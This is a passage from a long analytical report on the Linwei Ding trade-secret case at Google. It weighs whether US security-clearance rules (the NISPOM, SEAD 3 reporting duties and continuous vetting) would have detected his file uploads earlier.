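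The database was Google's way to "gather and integrate" information. It held the times and places of badge scans, records of login confirmations, and the internet addresses employees logged in from, which give a rough location. Automated tools and human analysts searched it for signs of malicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and alert the security team. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for those who traveled to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

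On coverage, this went well beyond the NISPOM. Google monitored the network where Ding's files actually were, which a cleared contractor need not do.

### Why the uploads looked ordinary

At the trial, Google's security staff explained why they had missed the uploads. The Wire China reported that a system named Santa records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity. Other software tracks six million uploads and downloads a day. If each file counted as one upload, the 129 files that Ding uploaded on May 21, 2022 would be about one in 46,500 of an average day's uploads and downloads.

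Matt Linton, a member of the team that investigated Ding, gave a second reason. Ding's copies lacked identifying details, so they resembled an employee's own notes when the software checked them.

Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Google had not labeled its documents correctly and that "no one seemed to know what the system was", according to Bloomberg Government. Fondo was arguing that the documents were not trade secrets, but if he was right about the labels, they would also have been a poor guide for software. Classified documents have standard markings that show their level and origin, but a filter can use these only while they stay attached to the text.

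Of the two explanations from Google's staff, the missing context is the stronger, because it accounts for the failure of a filter that looked for that context. The volume of data explains only why no person could read the logs. Software can compare one employee's transfers with that employee's past behavior or with colleagues' transfers, though it will also flag some innocent people. The logs were usable, because once Google had a reason to examine Ding's network activity, in late December 2023, it found the whole year of uploads.

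### Whether a mandated program would have done better

If Google had been a cleared contractor and Ding had somehow held a clearance, but his work files had still been unclassified, the required monitoring would not have covered the laptop and network he used. Google would have relied on the software it already had, and the NISPOM would not have made that software better at recognizing his copies.

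Combining records would not have helped in May 2022 either. Ding had so far only looked for another job, and Google's personnel, badge and travel records probably contained nothing unusual about him.

A mandated program would have had its best opportunity that winter, when Ding spent almost five months in China. A program official who considered his travel and file transfers together might have opened an inquiry and found the nearly 600 documents Ding had already uploaded. That could have prevented the rest of the theft, which continued until the following spring. But Google would have had to know where Ding was, and the indictment doesn't make clear whether it did. Someone would also have had to ask for his transfer logs. Google already had those logs, as well as rules on foreign travel, so a mandated program would have helped only if its official had been more persistent than Google's staff.

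The result would have been different if the government had classified the files. Google would have had to keep them on DCSA-authorized systems and monitor those systems. Copying the text to an ordinary laptop would have been a "data spill", the kind of violation that contractors report most often. But most of that protection comes from keeping classified work on separate systems, and a company could have an excellent insider threat program without separating its commercial engineering in this way.

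### The inquiry of December 2023

Google could not get some of the information it needed. It could not see Ding's messages to the recruiter or search his personal account, and it did not know about either start-up. Its filter did not detect the first year of uploads. These were gaps in information or technology, though a better program might have narrowed them.

By December 2023 Google also had evidence of the badge scans in California and the laptop in China, but it failed to connect the two. The company had designed its Impossible Location Signal for almost exactly this situation, yet according to The Wire China it did not flag the discrepancy. The indictment gives no reason. Google's automatic limits on access from China also did not stop the employee from uploading files from its network on December 2, while he was there.

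The intern's testimony suggests one reason badge records might have been a poor signal. If employees often scanned badges for colleagues who were working from home, the records would have shown many people in the office who were not there. Alerts for every mismatch between a badge scan and an employee's actual location could have been easy to ignore, but a mismatch between California and China should still have stood out.

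When Google investigator Bradley Fuller questioned Ding on December 8, he knew of a suspicious transfer and had the impression that Ding was not in the office. One of the false badge scans was from that same day. Comparing it with the laptop's location would have shown that something was wrong, and searching Ding's earlier transfers would have uncovered the main theft. Instead, Fuller closed the case based on a signed statement that Google could not check against Ding's personal account.

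By then Ding had already uploaded the trade secrets, but he had not yet copied the files from his cloud account to his own computer or booked his one-way flight to Beijing. With a fuller inquiry, Google could have suspended his access about three weeks earlier than it did and called the FBI about four weeks earlier.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat was "horrific" and "a big failure". That judgment, made with hindsight, is too harsh for May 2022, when Google had one day's uploads among millions and no other reason to suspect Ding. It is much fairer for December 2023, when Google was investigating Ding by name and needed only his records, so the number of log entries was no excuse. Ding's conviction does not show that Google protected its information well, because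 precautions can be reasonable enough to make information a trade secret and still fail badly.

Whether the NISPOM would have corrected this failure is less certain. It requires training in how to respond to a suspected threat, but it does not specify how far back an investigator must look or what evidence is enough to close a case. A cleared contractor with a written plan, a trained official and a satisfactory rating could have conducted the same short interview. The main difference is that if Ding had held a clearance, the uploads of December 2 would very likely have counted as adverse information, which Google would have had to report to the government even after he signed the statement.

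## What cleared employees and their employers must report

An employer can report only what it knows, and Google knew almost nothing about Ding's life outside work. SEAD 3 is meant to narrow this gap by requiring cleared employees to report on themselves and on each other. The employer has separate reporting duties under the NISPOM and also passes on what its employees disclose, usually through the facility security officer.

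### What employees must report about themselves

SEAD 3, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017), requires employees to report an activity before they take part in it or, if they don't, as soon as possible after it begins. They must report plans as well as actions, so the rule can apply to someone who is still negotiating a job abroad.

Some reporting duties depend on the level of clearance. The columns below follow SEAD 3 and DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, except for the item on cryptocurrency, which comes from guidance DCSA issued in August 2021. People with a Top Secret clearance must report everything in both columns.

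| Subject | Every clearance holder | Only at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Private trips abroad | |
| Personal ties | Contact with foreign intelligence; continuing close ties with foreign nationals | A foreign roommate for more than 30 days; a live-in partner or marriage, whatever the person's nationality |
| Foreign status | Applying for or receiving foreign citizenship; applying for, holding or using a foreign passport | Voting in a foreign election; adopting a child who is not a US citizen |
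| Business and property | Cryptocurrency backed by a foreign state or held with a foreign exchange | Direct involvement in foreign business; foreign bank accounts; foreign property |
| Money | Bankruptcy; debts more than 120 days overdue | Garnishment; unusual gains of $10,000 or more |
| Other events | Arrests; alcohol or drug treatment; attempts to obtain classified information by persuasion or pressure; journalists seeking such information | |
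| Colleagues | Worrying behavior by other cleared people | |

Direct involvement in foreign business, the item that best fits Ding's conduct, applies only at the Top Secret level. The lists also have some odd gaps. For example, an engineer with a Secret clearance must report knowingly keeping cryptocurrency with a foreign exchange, but not opening an ordinary bank account in the same country. Agencies may add their own requirements, so some people with Secret clearances have to report more.

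Officials use the 13 adjudicative guidelines to assess what they learn. The guideline on foreign influence covers ties and interests abroad that someone could use to pressure the employee. The guideline on foreign preference covers acts that favor another country over the United States. The guideline on outside activities covers work that conflicts with the employee's security duties, which can include a job with a foreign company. None of these guidelines requires a crime, so even a legal job in Beijing could put a clearance in doubt.

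The guidelines also reduce the difference between the two levels. In *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a presentation on the contractor rules, Exum and McEllen advise cleared people to report any of their own conduct that is inconsistent with the guidelines, even if SEAD 3 does not specifically list it. On that reading, an engineer with a Secret clearance should disclose a job at a Chinese start-up, but one who preferred not to could point out that SEAD 3 lists foreign business as reportable only at the Top Secret level.

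### Travel approval that amounts to notification

Under SEAD 3, employees must submit an itinerary and receive approval before any "unofficial" trip abroad. For contractors, a trip is unofficial unless it directly supports a US government contract, so the rule covers commercial business trips as well as vacations.

The Defense Department considers a contractor employee's trip approved once the employee and the employer have completed a few steps, as Exum and McEllen explain. The employee gives the employer notice and a complete itinerary. The employer reports the trip and provides a government guide to safe travel. If the destination appears in the Director of National Intelligence's worldwide threat assessment, as China does, the employer also arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. Nobody has to decide whether the trip is a good idea, although SEAD 3 lets an agency forbid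 one that poses an unacceptable risk.

The itinerary can still reveal foreign contacts. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid*, a checklist for security officers, employees must name any foreign nationals traveling with them and list planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens, with the reason for each. When they return, they must report unplanned contacts of the same kind, suspicious incidents and trouble with customs or the law. They have five business days to report any deviation from the itinerary.

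The volume of reports is a problem here too. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the cleared industrial workforce at over a million people. DCSA built a tool that lets companies submit trips in bulk, at intervals of up to 30 days, so the agency may receive a report after the traveler has left. The travel requirement began for cleared contractors only on August 24, 2022, three months after Ding's first upload.

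### Which foreign contacts count

SEAD 3 defines a "foreign national" as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so the term includes permanent residents. Employees must report a continuing relationship with a foreign national if it involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation, but not if they merely work together.

They must also report contact that involves an "exchange of personal information". Read literally, this could cover almost any conversation, so DCSA narrowed it for contractors. Their employees must report the contact only if they know the other person's name and nationality, the information is something they would not willingly make public, and the contact is likely to recur. A set of sample questions from DCSA also excludes information exchanged in commercial or professional dealings.

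Under these limits, employees don't have to report every conference and client. They probably also don't have to report a message to a recruiter, even one in China who has their résumé.

### What the employer must report

The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* lists what employers must report. The broadest duty covers adverse information about cleared employees. This includes facts that reflect badly on a person's integrity or character, and anything suggesting that the person may be less able to protect classified information or may be an insider threat. The employer must report it even after the employee has left.

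Companies may not base these reports on "rumor or innuendo", so a security officer has to judge when a colleague's suspicion is solid enough to pass on. Companies have some legal protection if they report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. The regulation cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 federal appeals court decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a report the rules require.

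The company must also report suspicious contacts, regardless of the other person's nationality. These include attempts to get classified information illegally or to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. The company must report changes in a cleared employee's status as well, including a new name, a change of citizenship, the end of employment and death.

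If a contractor learns that spying, sabotage, terrorism or subversion has taken place at one of its sites, or may have, it must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office and a copy to the agency that oversees its classified work. This duty applies whether or not the suspect has a clearance, unlike the duty to report adverse information. A cleared contractor that suspected an uncleared engineer of spying for China would have to tell the FBI. Copying trade secrets for a private start-up probably would not count, at least until the company saw some sign of a foreign state's involvement. Google had no such duty, but it went to the FBI about a week after learning of the Beijing pitch.

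Employees who do not trust their own management can use federal agency hotlines, which are set up for reporting security problems without fear of reprisal. The eCFR text requires contractors to tell all their personnel, including those without clearances, about these hotlines.

### What industry reports about foreign approaches

The DCSA industrial security representatives who inspect contractors also receive the contractors' suspicious contact reports, according to GAO. DCSA uses reports from industry to describe how foreign organizations try to obtain American technology.

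In the latest of these summaries, from January 2026, DCSA (2026) found that the most common method was sending a résumé to a cleared company, which accounted for 28 percent of reported attempts. Approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consulting, made up 21 percent, and the use of business relationships 16 percent. Organizations from East Asia and the Pacific were behind 43 percent of the incidents. DCSA named aeronautic systems and software among the most sought-after technologies, but its announcement gave no share for AI or computing and no total number of reports. GAO gave the number of incidents that DCSA reviewed in 2023 only as "thousands".

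These percentages cover only what companies noticed and chose to report, so they leave out approaches that succeeded unnoticed. They also mostly describe outsiders trying to get in or to get information from staff. Ding, by contrast, was a Google employee who sent his résumé to a recruiter helping him find a job in China. Only Ding could have reported that contact, because Google did not know about it.

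Reports from honest employees could still help in a case like Ding's. A recruiter who approaches one engineer may have approached others, and if several of them report the same name, DCSA can warn their employers. DCSA is campaigning for more such reports. But these reports help only if the recruiter contacts enough cleared people who recognize the approach as suspicious, and Ding's recruiter offered ordinary jobs at commercial companies.

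### Ding's record under the reporting rules

The table applies these rules to Ding as if he were a US citizen with a clearance, working for a cleared contractor. It matches each event to the provision that fits it best. The first upload was on May 21, 2022.

| Event | Provision | Level | Who would have had to report | Before the first upload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a recruiter in China, from August 2020 | SEAD 3, section F.2: foreign contacts | Secret and Top Secret, but probably exempt as professional dealings | Ding | Yes |
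| Job offer from Rongshu, June 2022 | SEAD 3, section H.1: foreign business | Top Secret only | Ding | No, about three weeks later |
| Stay in China, October 2022 to March 2023 | SEAD 3, section F.1: foreign travel | Secret and Top Secret | Ding, then his employer | No, five months later |
| Founding of Zhisuan, by May 30, 2023 | SEAD 3, section H.1: foreign business | Top Secret only | Ding | No, a year later |
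| Intern scans Ding's badge, December 2023 | SEAD 3, section F.3: conduct of colleagues; § 117.8(c)(1): adverse information | Secret and Top Secret | The intern, if cleared; the employer once it knew | No, 18 months later |

The recruiter's messages are the only event that clearly came before the first upload, and the guidance probably exempts them. However, SEAD 3 covers planned involvement in foreign business, and by early 2022 the recruiter had put Ding in touch with six companies. An official reading this strictly might conclude that someone with a Top Secret clearance who was seriously pursuing a job in China should already have reported it. But SEAD 3 does not define "direct involvement", and many people would not consider an unsuccessful job search involvement in a business.

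The job offer is a clearer case. If Ding had reported it in June 2022, the government would have had to analyze whether it posed a threat. The analysis might have led his employer to check his recent file transfers, though SEAD 3 does not require that step. A check that month would have found the first 129 files and could have prevented most of the uploads. With a Secret clearance, however, Ding could have argued he had nothing to report until he traveled.

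His October trip would have been reportable at either level. It is the strongest item in the table because the requirement is hard to dispute, but he had already uploaded about half of the alleged trade secrets by then. To report the trip truthfully, he would have had to list Rongshu as a planned contact. If the investor meetings that began in December were not yet planned when he left, he would have had to report them when he returned in March.

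A report about Zhisuan would have come too late to stop the main series of uploads, which ended on May 2, 2023. But it could have led Google to the copies in his account seven months before the company found them.

The badge scans came later still. SEAD 3 lists the behavior by colleagues that must be reported, including unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements, unexplained wealth, heavy debt, criminal conduct, misuse of government computer systems, and alcohol, drug and some mental health problems. It also covers anything else that raises doubts about a person's clearance. A request to fake someone's attendance would easily fit. But the duty applies only between cleared people, and the intern would also have had to report her own part in the deception.

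Google's rules on competing work and remote work from abroad covered some of the same activities. But the U.S. Department of Justice did not mention in the indictment any duty to declare vacations, foreign contacts or outside work that did not compete with Google. SEAD 3 would have required Ding to disclose more, and to report the trip before he left.

### Why a thief might not report, and why others don't

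All but one of the reports in the table depend on Ding telling the truth about himself, and he hid both start-ups from Google. He also signed a false statement about the stolen files, so he would probably have left a business meeting off an itinerary.

Clearance holders often fail to self-report, even when no theft is involved. ClearanceJobs, a job and news site for people with clearances, reported that DCSA received about 190,000 continuous vetting alerts in fiscal year 2022, and that well over half concerned issues the clearance holders had not reported beforehand. ClearanceJobs' *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* reported 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractors during part of fiscal year 2021, and 8,000 of the alerts concerned unreported issues. That is 42 percent of the alerts, though the article gives 48 percent.

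Most of those contractor alerts involved crime or money, which leave traces in databases. Messages with a start-up in Beijing do not, so the alerts cannot show how often people hide foreign contacts or jobs. Employees may well fail to report these more often, since they have more reason to report an arrest they expect the government to discover than messages on a private app.

An older figure also suggests that many problems went unreported. According to ClearanceJobs' *Self Reporting Potential Security Clearance Issues* (2011), the office that then handled contractors' clearances received about 8,000 incident reports a year from a workforce of about a million. That is fewer than one report for every hundred people, which seems low given that the reports covered everything from bankruptcies and drunk driving arrests to security violations.

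There is less evidence on reporting by colleagues and supervisors, and it is no more encouraging. ClearanceJobs summarized a study that found underreporting was the norm, however serious the conduct. As many as 93 percent of arrests, active warrants and protective orders were missing from the Defense Department's clearance database at the time, as were up to 81 percent of military discharges for alcoholism, drug use or crime. This was partly because separate reporting systems did not share information. But supervisors and officers were also reluctant to record anything until they had definitive proof, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

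The study mostly concerned the military, and a technology company might do better or worse. The Defense Department seems to have lacked good figures on reporting. *Technical Report 17-07*, its study of how it vets people with mental health conditions, recommended that the department begin tracking how often and how promptly people file incident reports of all kinds.

### What the rules can do about silence

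Reporting rules can help expose even employees who lie. Travel, for example, leaves an independent record at the border, and the government's automated checks can reveal a trip that an employee failed to declare. Ding would have taken a real risk by hiding his five months in China. It would have been safer for him to declare the trip and give a false reason, such as a family visit. The border records would then have matched his report but would not have shown that he was meeting investors.

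Colleagues are the second check, and SEAD 3 gives them a personal reason to report. The U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* warns that reporting "is not discretionary" and that people who fail to report facts about a coworker may put their own clearances at risk. That warning might have led a cleared intern to refuse to scan Ding's badge, but an intern who had already scanned it once would have had a reason to stay silent. There is no public evidence that any of Ding's colleagues at Google knew about Rongshu, so they may have been unable to report it.

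The best reply is that under SEAD 3, the government can revoke a clearance for failure to report alone. It need not show that the employee took anything or meant to help a foreign state. Ding's espionage convictions failed on that question of intent. Lawyers who represent clearance holders warned in an article for ClearanceJobs that failing to report a problem can create a second security concern. An arrest may be forgivable, but hiding it calls the person's judgment and reliability into question. If the government had discovered in early 2023 that an engineer with a Top Secret clearance was secretly the chief technology officer of a Chinese company, it would have had grounds to act before it had evidence of theft.

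The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals ensures due process before the government denies or revokes a contractor employee's clearance. Its director told the National Industrial Security Program's advisory committee that in one year the office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons, which set out the government's case, and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. He also estimated that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably (NISPPAC, 2026). Officials clearly do not treat every unreported debt or trip as disqualifying, and most people who break the reporting rules probably keep their clearances.

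The objection may also get the order of events wrong. As far as the evidence shows, Ding had not yet stolen anything in 2020 and 2021. He was an engineer looking for a job, with no obvious reason to lie about it. A duty to report the search might have led to a conversation about what he could take with him, or made him aware that someone was paying attention. But the guidance on professional contacts probably exempts this stage, and he already had stolen files to hide by the time the clearest duties applied to him.

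Even revoking Ding's clearance might not have protected the files, because they were unclassified. He could have kept opening the same internal pages on the same laptop unless his employer also restricted his access.

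## Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0

Continuous vetting depends less on anyone's honesty than the clearance system's other two mechanisms do. Employees can leave a job or a trip out of their reports, and colleagues can stay silent, but the government also checks cleared people against records that police, banks, courts and border officers keep for their own purposes. These checks are part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal personnel vetting that began in 2018, and they replace periodic reinvestigations.

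### Reinvestigation every five or ten years

The government used to investigate people before clearing them and then again every five or ten years, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, an article from a job board for cleared workers. The five-year interval normally applied to Top Secret clearances and the ten-year interval to Secret. Each reinvestigation repeated checks of records such as credit reports and criminal histories, according to Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). Between investigations, the government relied mainly on what employees and employers reported. If police arrested someone on the ten-year cycle a year after a check and nobody reported it, officials might not find out for another nine years.

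The government also had a backlog of about 725,000 cases in April 2018, including first-time investigations, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). The Performance Accountability Council, led by senior officials from four agencies, launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 that year. The government's web page on the reform, *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, explains that new technology and changing threats had made the old approach inadequate.

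Continuous checks seem to find problems sooner. DCSA estimates that they reveal problematic behavior an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret access, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret access. These estimates appear in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last months of 2025.

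The estimates look slightly high. If problems arose evenly throughout the old cycle, the average delay would have been half the interval between reinvestigations, or two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. Late reinvestigations could explain the difference, but the council does not describe DCSA's method. The estimates can also cover only problems that appear in the records DCSA checks.

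### From a record to a decision

People enter the program when they receive a clearance, and they stay in it while they remain eligible and an organization sponsors them. According to a DCSA notice, the agency introduced an "unenrolled" status in April 2026 for people who lose their affiliation with a sponsor, so an employee who resigns may drop out of the program.

Software runs the checks automatically, and a match produces an alert. DCSA's description of the process, *Continuous Vetting*, lists seven kinds of alert: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility, which seems to concern the status of the clearance itself.

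The FBI's Rap Back service (short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) keeps the fingerprints that people gave for their clearances and compares them with others in its database. If police fingerprint a cleared engineer after a drunk driving arrest, the FBI can match the prints and notify the vetting agency in real time. Matching fingerprints is more reliable than searching by name, which may miss an arrest or return somebody else's.

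At DCSA, an analyst first checks whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) reported that human analysts have to sort out false hits. DCSA also tracks whether anyone had already reported the event, since cleared people must report arrests. An official quoted in an October 2021 Department of War article called self-reporting "a critical piece of continuous vetting" and said the agency would rather know about an incident before the alert arrives.

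If the alert is valid, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what to do about the clearance. The engineer may keep the clearance with no further action, or DCSA may work with the engineer on the underlying problem or monitor the situation. In some cases DCSA suspends or revokes the clearance. A contractor's employee is then entitled to the legal process that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals provides.

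The employer may hear little about how an alert is investigated. In a GAO survey, an estimated 35 percent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that LaToya Coleman, who oversees security at the contractor ManTech, raised the problem with the industrial security program's advisory committee in September 2026. She said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions, and she asked DCSA to involve companies' security officers in resolving them. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people whose records produce alerts.

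### Public social media

Security Executive Agent Directive 5 (SEAD 5), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016, allows but does not require agencies to collect publicly available social media posts when they investigate someone for a clearance. Investigators may not ask for passwords, make people log in to a private account in front of them, or send a friend request to get around privacy settings. They may look only for information about the person under investigation, with narrow exceptions for matters such as a crime or a threat to national security.

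Social media is still only a planned source for continuous vetting. In 2021 DCSA's director, William Lietzau, said the reform would eventually add it, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. DCSA's current list of seven alert categories doesn't include it. Agencies may search social media in individual investigations, but a post does not appear to trigger an alert the way an arrest does.

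### Enrollment, alerts and the end of reinvestigations

By the end of June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the people the government plans to include, according to the Performance Accountability Council's latest *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Its chart shows between 4.4 million and 5 million people enrolled. The government had finished enrolling its national security workforce by January 2025, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), so the gap is in less sensitive jobs rather than among people with clearances. The program covered only 54 percent of workers in "nonsensitive public trust" positions, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. The council aims to finish enrollment by September 2028.

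About 948,000 people in the program work for private companies, roughly a quarter of the total according to a DCSA official whom Jamison cites. That would make the total about 3.8 million, which is lower than the council's figure. The official may have counted only people enrolled in DCSA's own service, since some agencies use a separate system belonging to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

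In 2025 DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that the agency was not yet continuously vetting all the public trust workers it had enrolled.

Alissa Czyz, a director at GAO, told a House subcommittee that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025 (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*). The closest public measure of how many alerts proved valid is the council's estimate that every 100 people enrolled produce about 1.13 "new actionable alerts" a quarter. For 4.5 million people, that would be about 51,000 a quarter, roughly half of Czyz's latest figure, although the two figures cover different periods. The council divides alerts by whether someone had already reported the matter, so the other half may include many accurate alerts about matters already reported.

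If contractor employees generate alerts at the typical rate, the 948,000 of them would produce about 10,700 new actionable alerts each quarter. Most alerts are probably minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. The department took an average of 13 days to review an alert. Its quarterly total is several times the number Czyz gave for the whole program, so it is probably counting raw matches that other agencies leave out.

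Serious alerts are also adding to investigators' work. During the spring of 2026, the number of pending cases in which an alert required further investigation by DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Continuous vetting loses some of its advantage over periodic checks when an alert takes months to resolve.

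All these statistics deserve some caution. GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. GAO was testing the figures agencies use for oversight, so the finding does not mean that 86 percent of alerts were wrong, but it does make small changes in the totals hard to interpret.

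In GAO's 2025 survey, about half of 45 federal agencies said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, and they named timely information as its main benefit. An estimated 22 percent of contractors agreed, while 45 percent saw no change. This difference makes sense if the government receives the alerts and companies often don't learn what is in them.

On February 25, DCSA (2026) announced that it would extend Rap Back to contractors after a pilot with a few companies. From April 1, it planned to enroll people whose fingerprints it had collected since May 2018, once their employers had given them the FBI's privacy notices. People with prints on file at the FBI since June 2010 come next, at no cost to their companies. DCSA has set no date for everyone else, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting. DCSA told NISPPAC in March that it was looking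 for ways to reduce or remove that cost.

At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies had already almost stopped ordering them. The number scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 between April and June 2026. Contractors' employees must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, under a policy DCSA (2026) announced in May.

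The council nevertheless lowered its rating of the reform's risk management from "fair" to "poor" between its reports for late 2025 and mid-2026. It blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. Many of those improvements depend on an unfinished computer system.

### The delayed computer system

The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) is meant to be the single system for federal vetting, connecting the databases that continuous vetting uses. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016, a year after two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people.

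The department expected to finish NBIS in 2019. After missing that date, it planned to deliver the initial functions by the end of fiscal year 2023 and retire the old systems a year later, but it missed those dates too. In early 2024 DCSA paused the program and decided to modernize the older systems rather than build everything from scratch. It now expects to complete development in fiscal year 2027.

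The department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024, including about $1.1 billion to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to maintain the old systems. It projects spending another $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2031. Czyz judged this cost estimate reliable, unlike the one GAO reviewed in 2023.

She was less confident in the schedule. The program had not identified its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish, and had not analyzed the risks to the schedule as a whole. Program officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent their method, which is to develop software in small steps and adjust along the way. Many software teams do work this way, but a program that has missed its dates for seven years needs some way to tell which delays matter. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones related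 to NBIS. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) lists both of its recommendations on the schedule as open.

Continuous vetting already works on the older systems, so these delays have not stopped the basic checks. But a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted the introduction of continuous vetting. The national security workforce is at an intermediate stage called 1.5, and the council doesn't expect the full version, 2.0, until fiscal year 2028.

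### Ding's records, category by category

DCSA had enrolled every Defense Department clearance holder in continuous vetting by October 2021, according to Military Times. If Ding had been a US citizen with a clearance, as assumed earlier, he would have been in the program at least seven months before his first upload. The table shows what is publicly known about him in each category the checks cover.

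| Category | Before the first upload, May 21, 2022 | Before he resigned, December 26, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal activity | No known arrest | No known arrest; prosecutors charged him in March 2024 |
| Terrorism | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| Financial activity | Nothing known | Nothing known; payments from Rongshu are possible |
| Credit | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| Foreign travel | No known trip | Nearly five months in China from October 2022; another stay in late 2023 |
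| Public records | Nothing known | Nothing known in the United States; his company registered in China in October 2023 |
| Eligibility | Nothing known | Nothing known |

"Nothing known" means the records could still have shown an overdue loan or a lawsuit that never came up at Ding's trial. But money problems would have helped explain why he stole, so prosecutors had a reason to mention them, and the public accounts of the trial contain no sign of them.

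Some of the checks had also probably not started before May 2022. Lietzau's descriptions in 2021 included travel, credit and suspicious transactions, but the official in the Department of War article said that only criminal and terrorism checks were running, and that financial activity and travel would follow. A news report quoted in a forum post, *DCSA provides "Continuous Vetting" update*, said that the system had begun with criminal activity, terrorism and eligibility, and that DCSA was adding the other four and planned to complete that stage in the fall of 2022. If these accounts are right, an alert about Ding's travel or finances might have been impossible before his first upload, whatever the records contained.

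Only three kinds of record in the table might have shown something before he resigned: his travel, any income from China, and the article the incubator MiraclePlus published about his company.

### What travel records could have shown

Travel is the only one of the three for which a government record almost certainly existed. Airlines send passenger lists to US border authorities, who would therefore have had records of Ding's flight to China on October 29, 2022, and his return on March 25, 2023. It is less clear whether continuous vetting would have flagged the trip, because DCSA lists foreign travel as a category but does not say which trips produce an alert. An alert might require, for example, an undeclared trip or a particular destination.

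If Ding had declared the trip, the border record would have matched his report. Only an undeclared trip would have given DCSA a clear reason to question him.

The trip would have looked more suspicious next to his file transfers. But the border record would have gone to DCSA, and the transfer logs were at Google. For the alert to help, DCSA would have had to contact the company, and contractors complain that the agency often doesn't involve them.

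In the best plausible case, continuous vetting would have led to Google hearing about Ding's departure in mid-November 2022. This assumes that the travel checks were running by the time he left, that his departure produced an alert, and that DCSA took about two weeks to review it, as the Department of Homeland Security does on average. By mid-November Ding had already uploaded about half of the alleged trade secrets, but Google could have prevented him from taking the rest.

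An alert about his second stay would have been much less useful, because he was not in China until late November 2023, more than six months after the main series of uploads ended. It could still have helped Google discover the earlier theft and take back the files before he copied them to his own computer. It could also have contradicted the badge scans that made him appear to be in California, but only if DCSA and Google had compared their records within days.

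### What financial records could have shown

Rongshu offered Ding about $14,800 a month. It is unclear whether the company paid him or, if so, into which country's banks. If it paid in full from the fall of 2022 until he resigned the following April, he would have received roughly $100,000.

American records might have contained none of this money, even though the sum was large. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and a check on financial activity could use those reports. But a payment from a Chinese company into a Chinese bank account would not have involved an American bank. If Ding had transferred the money to California, his bank would have reported the transfers only if it found them suspicious, and it might not have suspected regular payments to a well-paid engineer with family ties abroad.

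Other records would have depended on Ding to report his own income and accounts. US residents must declare their worldwide income on their tax returns, but tax returns are not among DCSA's seven categories. Residents must also report foreign bank accounts worth more than $10,000 to the Treasury, but a person hiding a job might not file. A credit report lists debts and payment history but not salary, so a second income would improve the report if it changed anything.

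The investment in Zhisuan is no more promising. On November 20, 2023, Ding agreed to sell a share of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate, but the money was for a business in Shanghai. There is no public evidence that the money passed through the United States before he resigned.

No one has shown that he had any foreign income to find before May 2022. Rongshu did not offer him the job until June.

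### What public information could have shown

MiraclePlus published an article on November 25, 2023, that described Ding's work at Google. Anyone who read it and knew he still worked there would have seen the problem immediately.

The article was public, so SEAD 5's limits on private accounts would not have kept investigators from reading it. An article on a company's website may not count as "social media" at all, and investigators can read public websites without relying on the directive. Finding the page would have been harder. DCSA does not list a search of the open internet among its routine checks. A search for "Linwei Ding" would probably have missed an article that gave his name in Chinese characters, and a search in Chinese could have returned other people with the same name.

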